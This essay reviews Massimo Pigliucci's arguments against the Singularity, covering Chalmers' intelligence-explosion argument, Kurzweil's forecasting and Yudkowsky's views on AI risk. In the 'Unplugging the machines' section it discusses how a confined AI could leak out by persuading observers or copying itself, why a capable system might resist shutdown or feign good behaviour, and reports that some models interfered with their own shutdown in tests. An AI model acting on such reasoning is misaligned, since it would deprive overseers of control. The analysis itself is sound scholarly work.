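# Massimo Pigliucci's Skepticism of the Singularity and AI Risk on Rationally Speaking

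## Pigliucci, Rationally Speaking and the meanings of "Singularity"

Massimo Pigliucci is an evolutionary biologist turned philosopher at the City University of New York. Between 2009 and 2014 he argued repeatedly against belief in the Singularity, a predicted period in which machine intelligence or technology changes human life beyond recognition. Most of his criticism appeared on his blog, Rationally Speaking, and the rest on a podcast of the same name, in a video debate and in a book chapter. He had three main opponents. The philosopher David Chalmers had set out a formal argument that machines will far surpass human intelligence. The inventor Ray Kurzweil forecasts the Singularity from trends in technology. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and rationality, thinks that a machine far more intelligent than humans could destroy humanity. Pigliucci held that the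 case for the Singularity was badly argued and that minds are probably not just computation.

### A biologist among the skeptics

Pigliucci holds doctorates in genetics from Ferrara, evolutionary biology from Connecticut and philosophy from Tennessee. According to his author's note in *Philosophy not in the business of producing theories*, he chaired the philosophy department at Lehman College, and his research interests included the nature of pseudoscience. In *Prof. Massimo Pigliucci*, the interviewer Socrates (2020) credits him with 165 technical papers in science and philosophy and several books on Stoicism.

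Philosophers call the task of telling science from pseudoscience the demarcation problem. Pigliucci and Maarten Boudry, a philosopher at Ghent, published a book on it in 2013. Pigliucci wrote that year that he usually has in mind a continuum with interesting differences along it when he takes up a demarcation question, and he does not believe in a sharp border. So when he called the Singularity "borderline" pseudoscience, he was placing it on a scale, and the word was milder than it sounds.

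The subject also tied him to the skeptics' movement, a loose network of societies, magazines and podcasts that examine claims about subjects such as the paranormal and alternative medicine. He was part of the movement well before he had his own podcast. In June 2005 he was the guest on *SGU Episode 3* (2005) of The Skeptics' Guide to the Universe, whose host, Steven Novella, was president of the New England Skeptical Society.

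The blog Rationally Speaking took its motto from the Marquis de Condorcet, the Enlightenment writer who thought that a public intellectual should track down prejudices wherever priests, schools and governments had hidden them. Pigliucci and several other people wrote for it. The tone was informal, and a post could mock an opponent and argue with him in the same paragraph. Pigliucci told readers in 2009 that no blog was a place for scholarly discussion and that he tried to pepper his columns with humor.

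The podcast began in 2010 with Julia Galef, a writer who had studied statistics at Columbia, as co-host. New York City Skeptics sponsored it, and Benny Pollak produced it in his Greenwich Village studio, according to Galef's short history on the Rationally Speaking site. Play Podcasts' *Rationally Speaking Podcast* lists the episodes. Many are typical of a skeptics' program, such as a vaccine specialist on alternative medicine, a climatologist on how we know that the planet is warming, and live recordings at a skeptics' conference. In others, the hosts argue about the foundations of ethics or whether the universe consists of mathematics. Pigliucci left in 2015 to work on other projects, and Galef continued alone.

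### Skeptics and rationalists

Galef linked the program to a second community, the readers and writers of LessWrong. Yudkowsky had built up that site after years of failing to interest people in the dangers of advanced AI. He concluded that they first needed to learn the basics of clear thinking, such as probability and the common biases of judgment, so he set about explaining them. In 2012 Galef co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, a Berkeley nonprofit that grew out of the same community, and was its president until 2016.

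Skeptics and rationalists both cared about evidence and enjoyed catching errors of reasoning. But skeptics mostly used these skills to reject extraordinary claims, whereas many people at LessWrong had reasoned their way to some. *Singularity Summit 2009 (quick post)*, a notice on the site, recommended a conference in New York that October where Chalmers and Kurzweil were due to speak, and said the organizers were trying to raise the intellectual level. The following month, Chalmers gave a talk on the Singularity at Pigliucci's university, which Pigliucci attended.

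The two hosts disagreed about transhumanism, the movement for using technology to radically change human bodies and minds. Galef (2010) defended it against writers who think that aging and death give life its meaning. Pigliucci had no objection in principle to longer or healthier lives, but he doubted that the aim needed a movement, and he answered her on their shared blog in *Why we don't need transhumanism* (Pigliucci, 2010).

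Pigliucci (2013) made his most direct statement about LessWrong on 4 January 2013, in *LessWrong on morality and logic*. He said that he was "not particularly sympathetic" to the site, largely because he thought of "the Singularity and related ideas as borderline pseudoscience." He added that two of his collaborators on the blog were fans of LessWrong or heavily involved in it. He named neither, though Galef fits the description. The rest of the post discusses two LessWrong essays on ethics, and in it he mostly sided with Yudkowsky.

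In his essay, Yudkowsky imagined three people who find an unclaimed pie at the same moment. One wants all of it, another thinks a third each would be fair, and the last thinks fairness means weighing everybody's idea of fairness. Yudkowsky argued that if nothing else distinguishes the three, "fair" means a mathematical procedure, equal division, so a fair share is a third each whatever any of them wants. Pigliucci thought this exactly right. Yudkowsky went further, arguing that no change in the physical state of the world could make it right to slaughter babies, so rightness must be a matter of logic, not physics, and logic "all the way down."

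Pigliucci rejected that last step. Logic needs axioms, and in his view the axiom that life and consciousness are better than, say, paperclips (Yudkowsky's example) comes from biology, not from logic or physics. He thought that morality makes sense for social animals with certain needs, and that moral reasoning extends the instincts these animals evolved to circumstances their ancestors never faced.

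In the other essay, the LessWrong contributor Wei Dai denied that morality is logical, because moral arguments have nothing like a proof and people keep overturning one with another. Pigliucci replied that logic includes inductive and probabilistic reasoning, where nobody expects a proof. He pointed out that people also deny the evidence on climate change and vaccines, which is no reason to give up that evidence.

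A commenter named Ian suggested that Pigliucci and Yudkowsky were closer than they seemed. He thought biology might explain why humans care about morality and not about paperclips, while logic still determines what morality requires. Pigliucci did not see how Yudkowsky could say that and still maintain "all the way down." Ian seems to have the stronger argument, because the two claims answer different questions. But his argument doesn't refute Pigliucci's main point that a creature with a different nature would start from different axioms.

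They also disagreed about the word "algorithm." Ian used it to mean any step-by-step procedure for reaching a conclusion, including deciding what to cook. Pigliucci answered that a definition that broad amounts to a demand for clarity, and that the technical word merely adds "a patina of pseudo-rigor." In most of what he wrote about minds and machines, he also disputed how much the language of computing explains.

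### Three ideas with one name

Pigliucci did not specify which Singularity he regarded as borderline pseudoscience, and the word has at least three meanings. Yudkowsky had complained about this confusion years earlier, in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that supports his work. He distinguished three schools of thought and gave each a modest "core claim" and a bolder "strong claim."

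Kurzweil's version of the Singularity is accelerating change. Its core claim is that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so a forecaster can predict with fair precision when a given invention, including human-level AI, will arrive. Kurzweil predicts the Singularity will occur around 2045.

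Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularized the word in 1983 with a different idea, a horizon beyond which prediction fails. This view holds that once technology produces minds smarter than ours, the future becomes stranger than most science fiction. In its strong form, the future becomes wholly unpredictable, because foreseeing what a superhuman mind would do requires being as intelligent as that mind. Yudkowsky illustrates this with IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves you could predict only if you played at its level. The example also counts against the strong form, since a spectator who cannot foresee a single move may still be able to predict that Deep Blue will win. Yudkowsky credits Vinge with coining the term, but the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had already used it in 1958, when he recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technology approaching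 "some essential singularity" in human history.

The intelligence explosion is the version that matters most for the debate over AI. It goes back to a 1965 article by I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War. *Introduction* (Awret, 2012), which opens a journal issue on Chalmers' work, quotes the central passage. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever." Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make.

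There is a gap in this reasoning. A machine may be able to improve on its own design and yet find each improvement harder than the one before. Yudkowsky's strong claim fills the gap with an assumption, which he borrows from nuclear chain reactions. Suppose that each improvement in intelligence leads, on average, to *k* further improvements of about the same size. If *k* is less than 1, the process dies out. Counting the first improvement, the total comes to

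1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1 / (1 − *k*),

which is two improvements when *k* is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. If *k* stays above 1, every round is larger than the one before it and growth continues until it meets a physical limit. Good's definition does not settle which side of 1 the true figure lies on.

Researchers still work with a more detailed form of Good's idea. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own development: better software, better chip technology, and more chip production. An explosion might need only the software loop, the software and chip technology loops together, or all three. The software loop has the shortest delays, because training a new model takes less time than building a chip factory.

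Yudkowsky observed that the core claims of the three schools support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, a forecaster who accepts accelerating change might predict the computers of 2099 by extending Moore's Law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The strong horizon claim rules out such a forecast. Assuming a constant doubling rate is also incompatible with an explosion, in which progress would speed up sharply once machines took over the research.

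Real thinkers differ in similar ways. The economist Robin Hanson accepts Chalmers' premises about machine intelligence, but Awret reports that he expects human-level AI soon more because of long-run trends in economic growth than because of Good's argument. Showing that such trends are unreliable would therefore weaken Hanson's case and Kurzweil's, but not Good's. Pigliucci's objections also need to be sorted by which argument they address.

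### The claim about risk

None of the three ideas implies that the outcome will be bad. The claim about AI risk adds that a superintelligent machine with the wrong goals could cause human extinction. This would require a machine that is far better than people at achieving its goals, and whose goals leave no place for human survival. The machine need not be malicious, since one whose only goal was to make as many paperclips as possible would have a use for the materials and energy that people live on. An intelligence explosion isn't necessary either, because a machine that took fifty years to reach that level could also have the wrong goals. A sudden rise would leave people less time to notice and correct the mistake.

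Good was hopeful. He wrote that the "survival of man depends on the early construction" of an ultraintelligent machine, a line quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*. But he added the condition, included in the excerpt at Bookmate, that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Yudkowsky made that condition his life's work. He does not expect a machine with bad goals to correct them on its own, and he explains why by saying that Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not now want people to die. In the same way, a machine able to rewrite itself would have reason to protect whatever goals it already had.

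In his post on morality, Pigliucci concedes more to this argument than he seems to have noticed. If concern for life rests on the biology of social animals, a machine without that biology has no reason to share the concern, however well it reasons. He could still deny that anyone will build such a machine, or that the arguments for expecting one are good, the points on which he disagreed with Chalmers, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky.

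### Pigliucci's main contributions, 2009–2014

- **November 2009:** a blog post on Chalmers' talk about the Singularity.
- **May 2010:** a video debate with Yudkowsky on Bloggingheads.tv; MIRI's *New Transcript* (2013) announced the written version.
- **September 2010:** podcast 17, on transhumanism.
- **11 April 2011:** a post on Kurzweil, Pigliucci (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*.
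- **July 2013:** a post by Pigliucci on the computational theory of mind, the view that thinking is a kind of computation.
- **5 August 2013:** a second post on computation, Pigliucci (2013), about what the mathematics of computing implies for the mind.
- **27 October 2013:** podcast 95, Rationally Speaking's *The computational theory of mind (Gerard O'Brien)* (2013), with a philosopher of mind from Adelaide.
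- **27 July 2014:** podcast 113, on the Turing test, which asks whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation.
- **2014:** a chapter on mind uploading, the copying or transfer of a person's mind to a computer, in a collection by Russell Blackford and Damien Broderick.

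## The intelligence explosion: Pigliucci against Chalmers

Pigliucci wrote his November 2009 post on Rationally Speaking the day after he heard Chalmers speak at the Graduate Center of the City University of New York. Chalmers published the argument in 2010, in "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (*Journal of Consciousness Studies*), which includes some of what Pigliucci found missing from the lecture. The post is also rude. Pigliucci blames Chalmers' views on too much science fiction, makes fun of his haircut and complains that talks like this give philosophy a bad name.

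### The argument in the talk and in the paper

As Pigliucci reported it, Chalmers argued that AI is coming soon, that AI+ will soon follow it, and that AI++ will soon follow that. Each claim held only "absent defeaters," meaning unless something got in the way. The version in the paper, which Awret summarizes, is more careful:

1. AI will exist before long.
2. If AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
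3. If AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. Therefore AI++ will exist before too long.

Every line of the argument again includes the condition about defeaters. Chalmers repeated his definitions in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), where he answered 26 commentaries on the paper. AI is machine intelligence at the human level, and AI+ is machine intelligence above that level. AI++ is as far beyond the smartest people as people are beyond a mouse. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Pigliucci's summary leaves out these time scales, so a claim about the next few centuries reads like a forecast for the next few years.

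Chalmers has two arguments that AI will exist. One is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to emulate it, which means reproducing its workings on a computer closely enough to get the same behavior. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence by a mechanical process, so engineers should be able to produce it too. By 2012 he relied mainly on the emulation argument. We cannot easily tell from our own existence how hard it was for evolution to produce intelligence, because only planets where it did so have anyone to ask the question.

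The step from AI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can improve after it has produced AI. He lists direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution, but not brain emulation. If machine learning produces AI, for instance, a better learning algorithm or a longer learning process should produce AI+. An exact copy of a brain might run faster than the original but would otherwise be no more intelligent, so his main argument for AI, which relies on brain emulation, does not by itself lead to AI+.

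Chalmers relies on the proportionality thesis for the last step, to AI++. The thesis claims that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. A machine 10% more intelligent than its designer could then design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on.

### Extrapolation, definitions and defeaters

Chalmers never mentions Pigliucci in his 2012 reply. Pigliucci was not among the commentators, though some of them raised similar objections. Richard Brown, a philosopher who had also been at the talk, answered Pigliucci directly in *The Singularity, Again*, on the blog Philosophy of Brains.

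According to Pigliucci, Chalmers projected an explosion of intelligence from the rapid growth of computing power. Pigliucci objected that extrapolation is a poor way to predict anything unless you understand what is causing the trend, and that nobody understands the causes of intelligence. When he raised this in the question period, Chalmers denied having used the word "extrapolation," but several colleagues assured Pigliucci that Chalmers had. A reader of the blog added that the same reasoning would predict that racing cyclists, if they keep getting faster, will one day break the sound barrier unless something prevents it.

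Brown could not remember whether Chalmers had used the word, but was sure the argument didn't depend on it. Evolution is blind and dumb, he wrote, and it seems reasonable to expect people to do at least as well. If they use an extendible method, a series of small improvements leads to AI+, which would be better than people at designing AI. This answers Pigliucci's main point, because the argument does not require computing power to keep growing at its past rate. Chalmers's dates, however, do rely on guesswork about future technology. In 2012 he gave estimates that he admitted "are not science," allowing until the end of this century for simulating the brain's cells and their connections, another century for the rest of its structure, and a century after that for a body and surroundings.

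Pigliucci also complained that Chalmers "consistently refused" to define AI, AI+ or AI++, and that he gave no reason for any premise and left his audience to prove him wrong. The paper contains both the definitions and the reasons, and some of them were probably in the talk as well. One commenter, who linked to a recording, said that Chalmers does define the three terms. Chalmers also seems to have given at least one reason, since Pigliucci mocks him for saying that AI++ would come about by simulated evolution in a virtual environment, and artificial evolution is one of the extendible methods.

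Pigliucci thought the phrase "absent defeaters" made the argument impossible to refute. Chalmers had told him that a defeater could be almost any obstacle created by people or nature. Pigliucci said the argument therefore amounts to claiming that something is true unless something else proves it false. Brown did not address this objection in his post. Chalmers later sorted defeaters into two kinds, situational and motivational. Situational defeaters include catastrophes and resource shortages, while motivational ones include a decision by intelligent systems not to build successors.

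These are still broad categories, but they don't make the argument empty. Suppose there is no catastrophe, money and chips are plentiful, and people and machines all want to build better machines, yet each generation finds only tiny improvements. Then the premise is false, because these systems lack the capacity to build AI++ rather than being prevented from using it. But the condition does leave Chalmers without any estimate of how likely AI++ is. The philosopher Jesse Prinz argued that humanity would probably destroy itself first, and Chalmers replied that he was happy enough with the limited conclusion.

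Pigliucci and Chalmers disagreed less about computing power than Pigliucci thought. Pigliucci argued that computers already far exceeded the human mind in power and speed but were still nowhere near intelligent, so they must lack something other than power. One commenter disputed the comparison, pointing out that an Intel processor of the time had about 730 million transistors, while a brain has a hundred billion neurons, each of which does more than a transistor. Chalmers also doesn't equate intelligence with computing power, or even with information processing. In 2012 he wrote that a reader could replace "intelligence" with "understanding" and his argument would still hold.

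Pigliucci's point does count against anyone who infers growth in intelligence from growth in hardware. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) notes that the best circuits went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains in performance.

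### Ten percent per generation

Pigliucci's objection about measurement is harder to answer. Telling AI from AI+ or AI++ requires some way to measure intelligence, and he doubted that anyone had one. Chalmers told the audience that he needed only a quantity he called G, which he linked to a set of cognitive capacities, and that it needed more work. Brown doesn't address this in his remarks on Pigliucci. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI researcher Marcus Hutter was far more sympathetic to Chalmers, but he too thought the argument needed a more careful account of what intelligence is.

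A small calculation shows what depends on it. Suppose that each generation of machines is 10% more capable than the one before. After 25 generations, ability has multiplied by 1.1²⁵, or about 10.8 times. Now suppose that the first gain is 10% and every later gain is half the previous one, so 5%, then 2.5%, then 1.25%. The product

1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × …

levels off at about 1.21. However many generations follow, the total improvement never passes about 21%. In both cases every machine designs a better machine, just as Good imagined, but in the second case the result is barely AI+.

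The AI researcher Drew McDermott made this objection in his commentary. Chalmers replied that he had defined the sequence so that every generation improves on the last by at least some fixed amount, which excludes gains that shrink toward zero. His definition fixes the logical problem but doesn't show whether real machines would improve that way, so he also needs the proportionality thesis. He thought the success of his argument might depend largely on this thesis, and he was disappointed that none of the commentators had concentrated on it.

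Chalmers supports the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. A relatively small difference in design ability, he says, separated Turing, who designed a computer, from people who designed nothing of importance. Thorstad has since objected that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. Skeptics can accept that progress sometimes speeds up for a while, but they doubt that it can keep doing so over many generations, because good ideas become harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, for example, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, and companies kept Moore's Law going only by spending far more on research. Thorstad adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers.

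Chalmers responds to the objection about diminishing returns by arguing that more intelligent systems will invent new methods, so they won't have to rely on smaller and smaller gains from the old ones. That may be true, but he offers little evidence for it. Pigliucci's complaint about the burden of proof is fair on this point, though not as a criticism of the whole paper.

The calculation also assumes that "10% more capable" has a definite meaning. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses chess to show why it may not. Elo ratings, the usual measure of a chess player's strength, are logarithms of a more basic measure that gives the odds of one player beating another. If a chess program rated 2,000 is followed by 25 generations, each 10% stronger than the last on the basic measure, strength on that measure multiplies about 10.8 times. The same improvement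 raises the Elo rating by 16.6 points a generation, to about 2,414, which is an increase of 21%.

So the meaning of the proportionality thesis is unclear until someone chooses a scale. Ord points out that some conclusions hold even if the scale changes, since anything that grows without limit also has a logarithm that grows without limit. But Chalmers' conclusion is about how far machines will get within centuries, not whether they will improve without limit. He can fairly say that even without a unit of intelligence, we would recognize a machine that was as far above us as we are above mice. But without a unit, he can't show that a series of 10% steps would lead to such a machine.

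### Unplugging the machines

In the talk, Chalmers suggested two ways to stop AI++ from driving humanity to extinction. People could keep it from "leaking" out of the virtual world where it had evolved, or select for moral values during its evolution. Pigliucci thought it would be easiest to unplug the machines running the virtual world. He also asked what leaking could mean, and whether it would be like a Star Trek hologram gone nuts.

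In the paper, Chalmers discusses a "leakproof" singularity, where designers confine AI to a virtual world that it cannot get out of. A program leaks when it starts to affect the world outside its computer, perhaps through a network connection or by persuading the people who read its output. But people build a confined AI to learn from it, and whatever they learn is a way for it to influence them. Chalmers wrote in 2012 that the greatest danger of leakage comes from simulations that somebody observes. Roman Yampolskiy, who studied the confinement problem in detail, thought that people should never release the AI, even if they had reason to believe it benign. Chalmers was not sure he agreed. He thought somebody would probably build an unconfined AI+ sooner or later and that it would be better for the first one to be benign, which is a reason to work on its values as well as its confinement.

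Unplugging would stop a system that runs in one place and whose owners already know it is dangerous. If the system has copied itself to other computers, unplugging one of them would not stop it. The owners may also suspect nothing, or depend on the system too much to switch it off.

A capable system might resist as well. Whatever its goal, a machine will usually have a better chance of achieving it if it keeps running, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even if nobody gave it a desire to survive. Writers on AI safety call this an instrumental goal, meaning one that is useful for many ends, and *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) puts self-improvement in the same class. A machine that plans better than people do might behave well until they could no longer stop it. A machine with a reason to resist may still lack the power to, and designers may find a way to build machines that accept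 shutdown. But people's safety would then depend on the design, and Pigliucci's point was that they wouldn't need to worry about it. Researchers have since seen some language models interfere with their own shutdown in tests.

Unplugging is not an objection to the argument for AI++ either, because Chalmers allows for defeaters, and switching the machines off before AI++ arrives would be one.

### AI's record since 2009

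Pigliucci wrote in 2009 that the field of AI had "little progress to show after decades of attempts." He thought the likely reason was that human intelligence may not be algorithmic, at least not in the way computer programs are. When readers objected, he replied that Deep Blue played chess extremely well but was still nowhere near intelligent.

Even at the time, this was a weak argument against Chalmers. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander also argued from the state of the field that human-level AI was far off. Chalmers replied that the state of the field might cast doubt on predictions of AI within years or perhaps decades, but hardly on his own prediction, which allowed centuries.

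The claim itself looks much less plausible now. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and in 2026 AI proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. On some tests of abstract reasoning, the best models went from solving almost none of the problems in early 2025 to almost all of them by late 2026.

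AI also does much of the work of building AI. 智东西's *即将IPO的大模型巨头，劝你暂停AI研究* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives figures from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from single digits before February 2025. In one AI safety project, agents running on Claude proposed the hypotheses and designed and ran all the experiments. They closed 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week.

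Pigliucci could still argue, as he did about Deep Blue, that a machine may do a task very well without being intelligent. That argument was reasonable for chess, but it is much less convincing for systems that prove theorems, write software and run experiments. Ord notes, however, that a model could do very well on current tests and still lack abilities such as learning continually or from few examples. None of this settles whether brains work like computers, but Pigliucci can no longer cite a lack of progress as a sign that they don't.

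### From faster research to an explosion

These results make it much more likely that human-level AI is near. Whether an explosion would follow is a separate question, and the best evidence on it comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. As Ben Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-defined tasks. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports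 that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

Less than a year earlier, the skeptical paper *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) had reported no sign of acceleration and no system capable of sustained, autonomous self-improvement. METR's finding makes the first claim out of date, but not the second. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that AI could not yet design and develop its own successor without people, and that reaching that point was "not inevitable."

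In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the study, estimates how much AI would have to add to researchers' labor to double the pace of AI progress. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better algorithms, so if only algorithmic progress speeds up, it must be two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both experiments and labor. In a simple model where the two matter about equally, labor has to increase by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or four to nine times. Because the easy ideas also run out sooner, Cotra estimates that labor would have to increase roughly ten times, though she is very uncertain.

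Cotra thinks that the acceleration could compound very quickly, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But by the same calculation, returns diminish steeply, with twice the progress taking about ten times the labor. An explosion requires better models to add research labor faster than the remaining problems get harder. In terms of Yudkowsky's chain reaction, *k* must stay above 1, and we can't tell whether it will from one doubling at one company.

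The length of each generation also matters. Twenty-five generations take fifty years if each lasts two years, and about four years if each lasts two months. Ord argues that this time can shrink a lot but probably not to zero, because training a model takes months and developing a new way to make chips can take decades. He thinks it plausible that progress would speed up as machines took over the research, continue for a while at a fast but steady exponential rate, and then level off. It might level off far above human intelligence or not very far above it.

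## Technological forecasting: Pigliucci against Kurzweil and the transhumanists

Kurzweil bases his case for the Singularity on a trend that he believes runs through the whole history of life and technology. Because his case does not start from a machine that redesigns itself, doubts about an intelligence explosion do not address much of it. Pigliucci challenged the trend in April 2011, in a long post about the first chapter of Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*. He granted that Kurzweil was a successful inventor, whose companies had produced text-reading software, speech recognition and a music synthesizer, but concluded that Kurzweil was a crank as a futurist.

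### The law of accelerating returns

In that chapter, available as The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005), Kurzweil proposes a "law of accelerating returns." He thinks that technology continues biological evolution, and that evolution inherently speeds up because each stage supplies the tools for the next. DNA made brains possible, brains made technology possible, and engineers now use each generation of computers to design the next. He adds that as computers become cheaper and more useful, companies spend more on improving them, so the growth rate itself rises.

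Kurzweil divides history into six epochs according to what carries information. Atoms came first, followed by DNA, then brains, then hardware and software. The Singularity begins the fifth epoch, in which human intelligence merges with its technology. In the sixth, intelligence spreads from Earth, reorganizes matter and energy for computation, and "the universe wakes up."

He also puts numbers on the acceleration. The rate of technical innovation doubles every decade, he says, so the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He seems to get this figure by crediting each decade with the rate it reaches at its end:

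10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460.

If the rate rises smoothly instead, the total is about 14,800 years. That difference matters less than the uncertainty about what a "year of progress" measures.

### Evolution, milestones and destiny

Pigliucci doubted that technological change can be measured on a single scale. He wrote that you can plot the speed of microprocessors, but that this is only one aspect of it, and he called the doubling of the "paradigm-shift rate" pure nonsense on stilts. A reader who defended Kurzweil compared the method to estimating the number of birds in a forest from a sample. But a sample has to be representative, and computer chips are famous because they improved so fast. Airliners, by contrast, cruise no faster than they did in the 1960s. The reader made a better point in saying that Pigliucci hardly addressed the narrower claim, that the price-performance of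 information technology improves exponentially. Kurzweil had plenty of data for that, but he wanted the law to cover biology, the economy and the amount of human knowledge too.

Pigliucci, who trained as an evolutionary biologist, argued that "evolution" means different things in Kurzweil's different epochs. In his account, cosmic evolution is just change over time, biological evolution creates order without aiming at anything, and technology requires intelligent designers. He knew of no sensible measure by which biological evolution had been accelerating for billions of years. If he is right, the history of reptiles and mammals is no evidence about computers. Even Kurzweil's defenders in the comments gave up the evolutionary part of his theory.

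Kurzweil's chart plots milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer by how long ago each happened and how long the next one took to arrive. On logarithmic scales, the points fall near a straight line. Pigliucci called the events an arbitrary assemblage, lined up to give an impression of progress. Kurzweil had anticipated this objection in the chapter, where he wrote that the line does not depend on his own selection, because it also appears when he combines fifteen lists from sources such as Carl Sagan and the Encyclopaedia Britannica. The physicist Theodore Modis grouped the events on these lists into 28 milestones and found the same progression.

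Fifteen lists are better than one, but their compilers were all looking back from the present, and people record the recent past in finer detail. Suppose a compiler picks one event from a billion years ago, one from a hundred million, one from ten million, and so on down to ten years. The gap after each event is then nine tenths of its age (900 million years, 90 million, 9 million), and the points form a straight line whatever the events are. Someone who did this in 1900 would have found the line running toward 1900. Technology has surely sped up since the Stone Age, but this kind of chart can't show that the acceleration is smooth or where it is going.

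Pigliucci also objected to the purpose that Kurzweil reads into cosmic history. Kurzweil's epochs reminded him of the *scala naturae*, the old ranking that ascends from minerals through plants, animals and people to angels and God. Kurzweil invites the comparison when he says the universe's "destiny" is to be saturated with intelligence. But Pigliucci overreached when he accused Kurzweil of Intelligent Design for marveling at how well the constants of physics suit the growth of complexity. Kurzweil's argument does not need a designer, and he goes on to mention the anthropic principle, the idea that only a universe that allowed us to evolve would contain anyone to observe it.

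### The "Pigliucci paradox"

The post ends with what Pigliucci thought might be a "knock down argument." In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues where all the aliens were, if intelligent life was as common as they supposed. Pigliucci asked the same about the Singularity, and jokingly named the puzzle after himself. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A civilization that goes through a Singularity fills the universe with its intelligence.
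2. Earth is not special, so if a Singularity is going to happen here, others have happened elsewhere.
3. Some of them happened long enough ago for their effects to have reached us.
4. We would notice those effects.
5. We have noticed nothing of the kind.
6. Therefore no Singularity is going to happen here.

The first premise is Kurzweil's own. He expects intelligence to spread at the highest speed possible and suggests that there may be ways around the speed of light, which Pigliucci said would be a miracle. The argument doesn't require faster-than-light travel. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) puts the time needed to spread through the galaxy at 1 to 100 million years, and the galaxy's disk is about 10 billion years old, so there has been enough time within our galaxy. Intelligence from more distant galaxies may not have had time to reach us, since a Singularity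 that began a billion years ago in a galaxy two billion light-years away cannot have affected us yet. The same paper suggests that civilizations may be unable to sustain exponential growth, in which case they would never fill the galaxy. Kurzweil can hardly use that explanation, because his forecast depends on exponential growth continuing.

We might not notice an AI expanding through space. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) describes how a rational AI might expand quietly, to preserve life and knowledge rather than to maximize its energy use. That does not fit Kurzweil's sixth epoch, in which intelligence remakes matter everywhere. An expansion at nearly the speed of light would also be hard to observe, because it would arrive soon after the first light from it, and a planet it had already overrun might have no astronomers left. Our being here to look may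 therefore be weaker evidence against such an expansion than it seems.

The second premise is the weakest. Intelligent life could be extremely rare even if the laws of nature are the same everywhere. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, show how easily people overlook this possibility. Suppose a civilization arises at a star only if nine things happen, and our best guess for the chance of each is 1 in 10. Multiplying gives one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should contain about 100 civilizations, and an empty one is almost impossible. But suppose we know only that each chance lies somewhere between 0 and 0.2. Several may then be tiny, and the chance that the galaxy is empty rises to about 21%.

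For a more realistic figure, Sandberg and colleagues drew each factor at random from published estimates, many times. The result was a 30% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 10% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. They think the published estimates greatly understate the uncertainty about the origin of life, which strengthens their case.

Pigliucci's argument has some force against Kurzweil's sixth epoch, but it is far from conclusive. Someone might be 50% confident that Singularities happen and spread visibly, and put the chance that we are alone at 10%. A silent sky is certain if Singularities don't spread, but has only a 10% chance if they do and every other civilization has had time for one. By Bayes' rule, the silence should lower this person's confidence from 50% to about 9%. If the chance that we are alone is 30%, confidence falls to 23%, and if it is 90%,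 only to 47%.

Kurzweil (2008) had answered it three years earlier, in *What Have You Changed Your Mind About?* He reckoned that a civilization needs only about 250 years to go from sending messages on horseback to filling its solar system with intelligence. Any civilizations ahead of us should be producing "trillions of trillions" of noticeable signals. Since nobody has seen one, he concluded that other civilizations do not exist. He admitted that it seems unlikely that we are in the lead, but found this no stranger than a universe so precisely suited to life.

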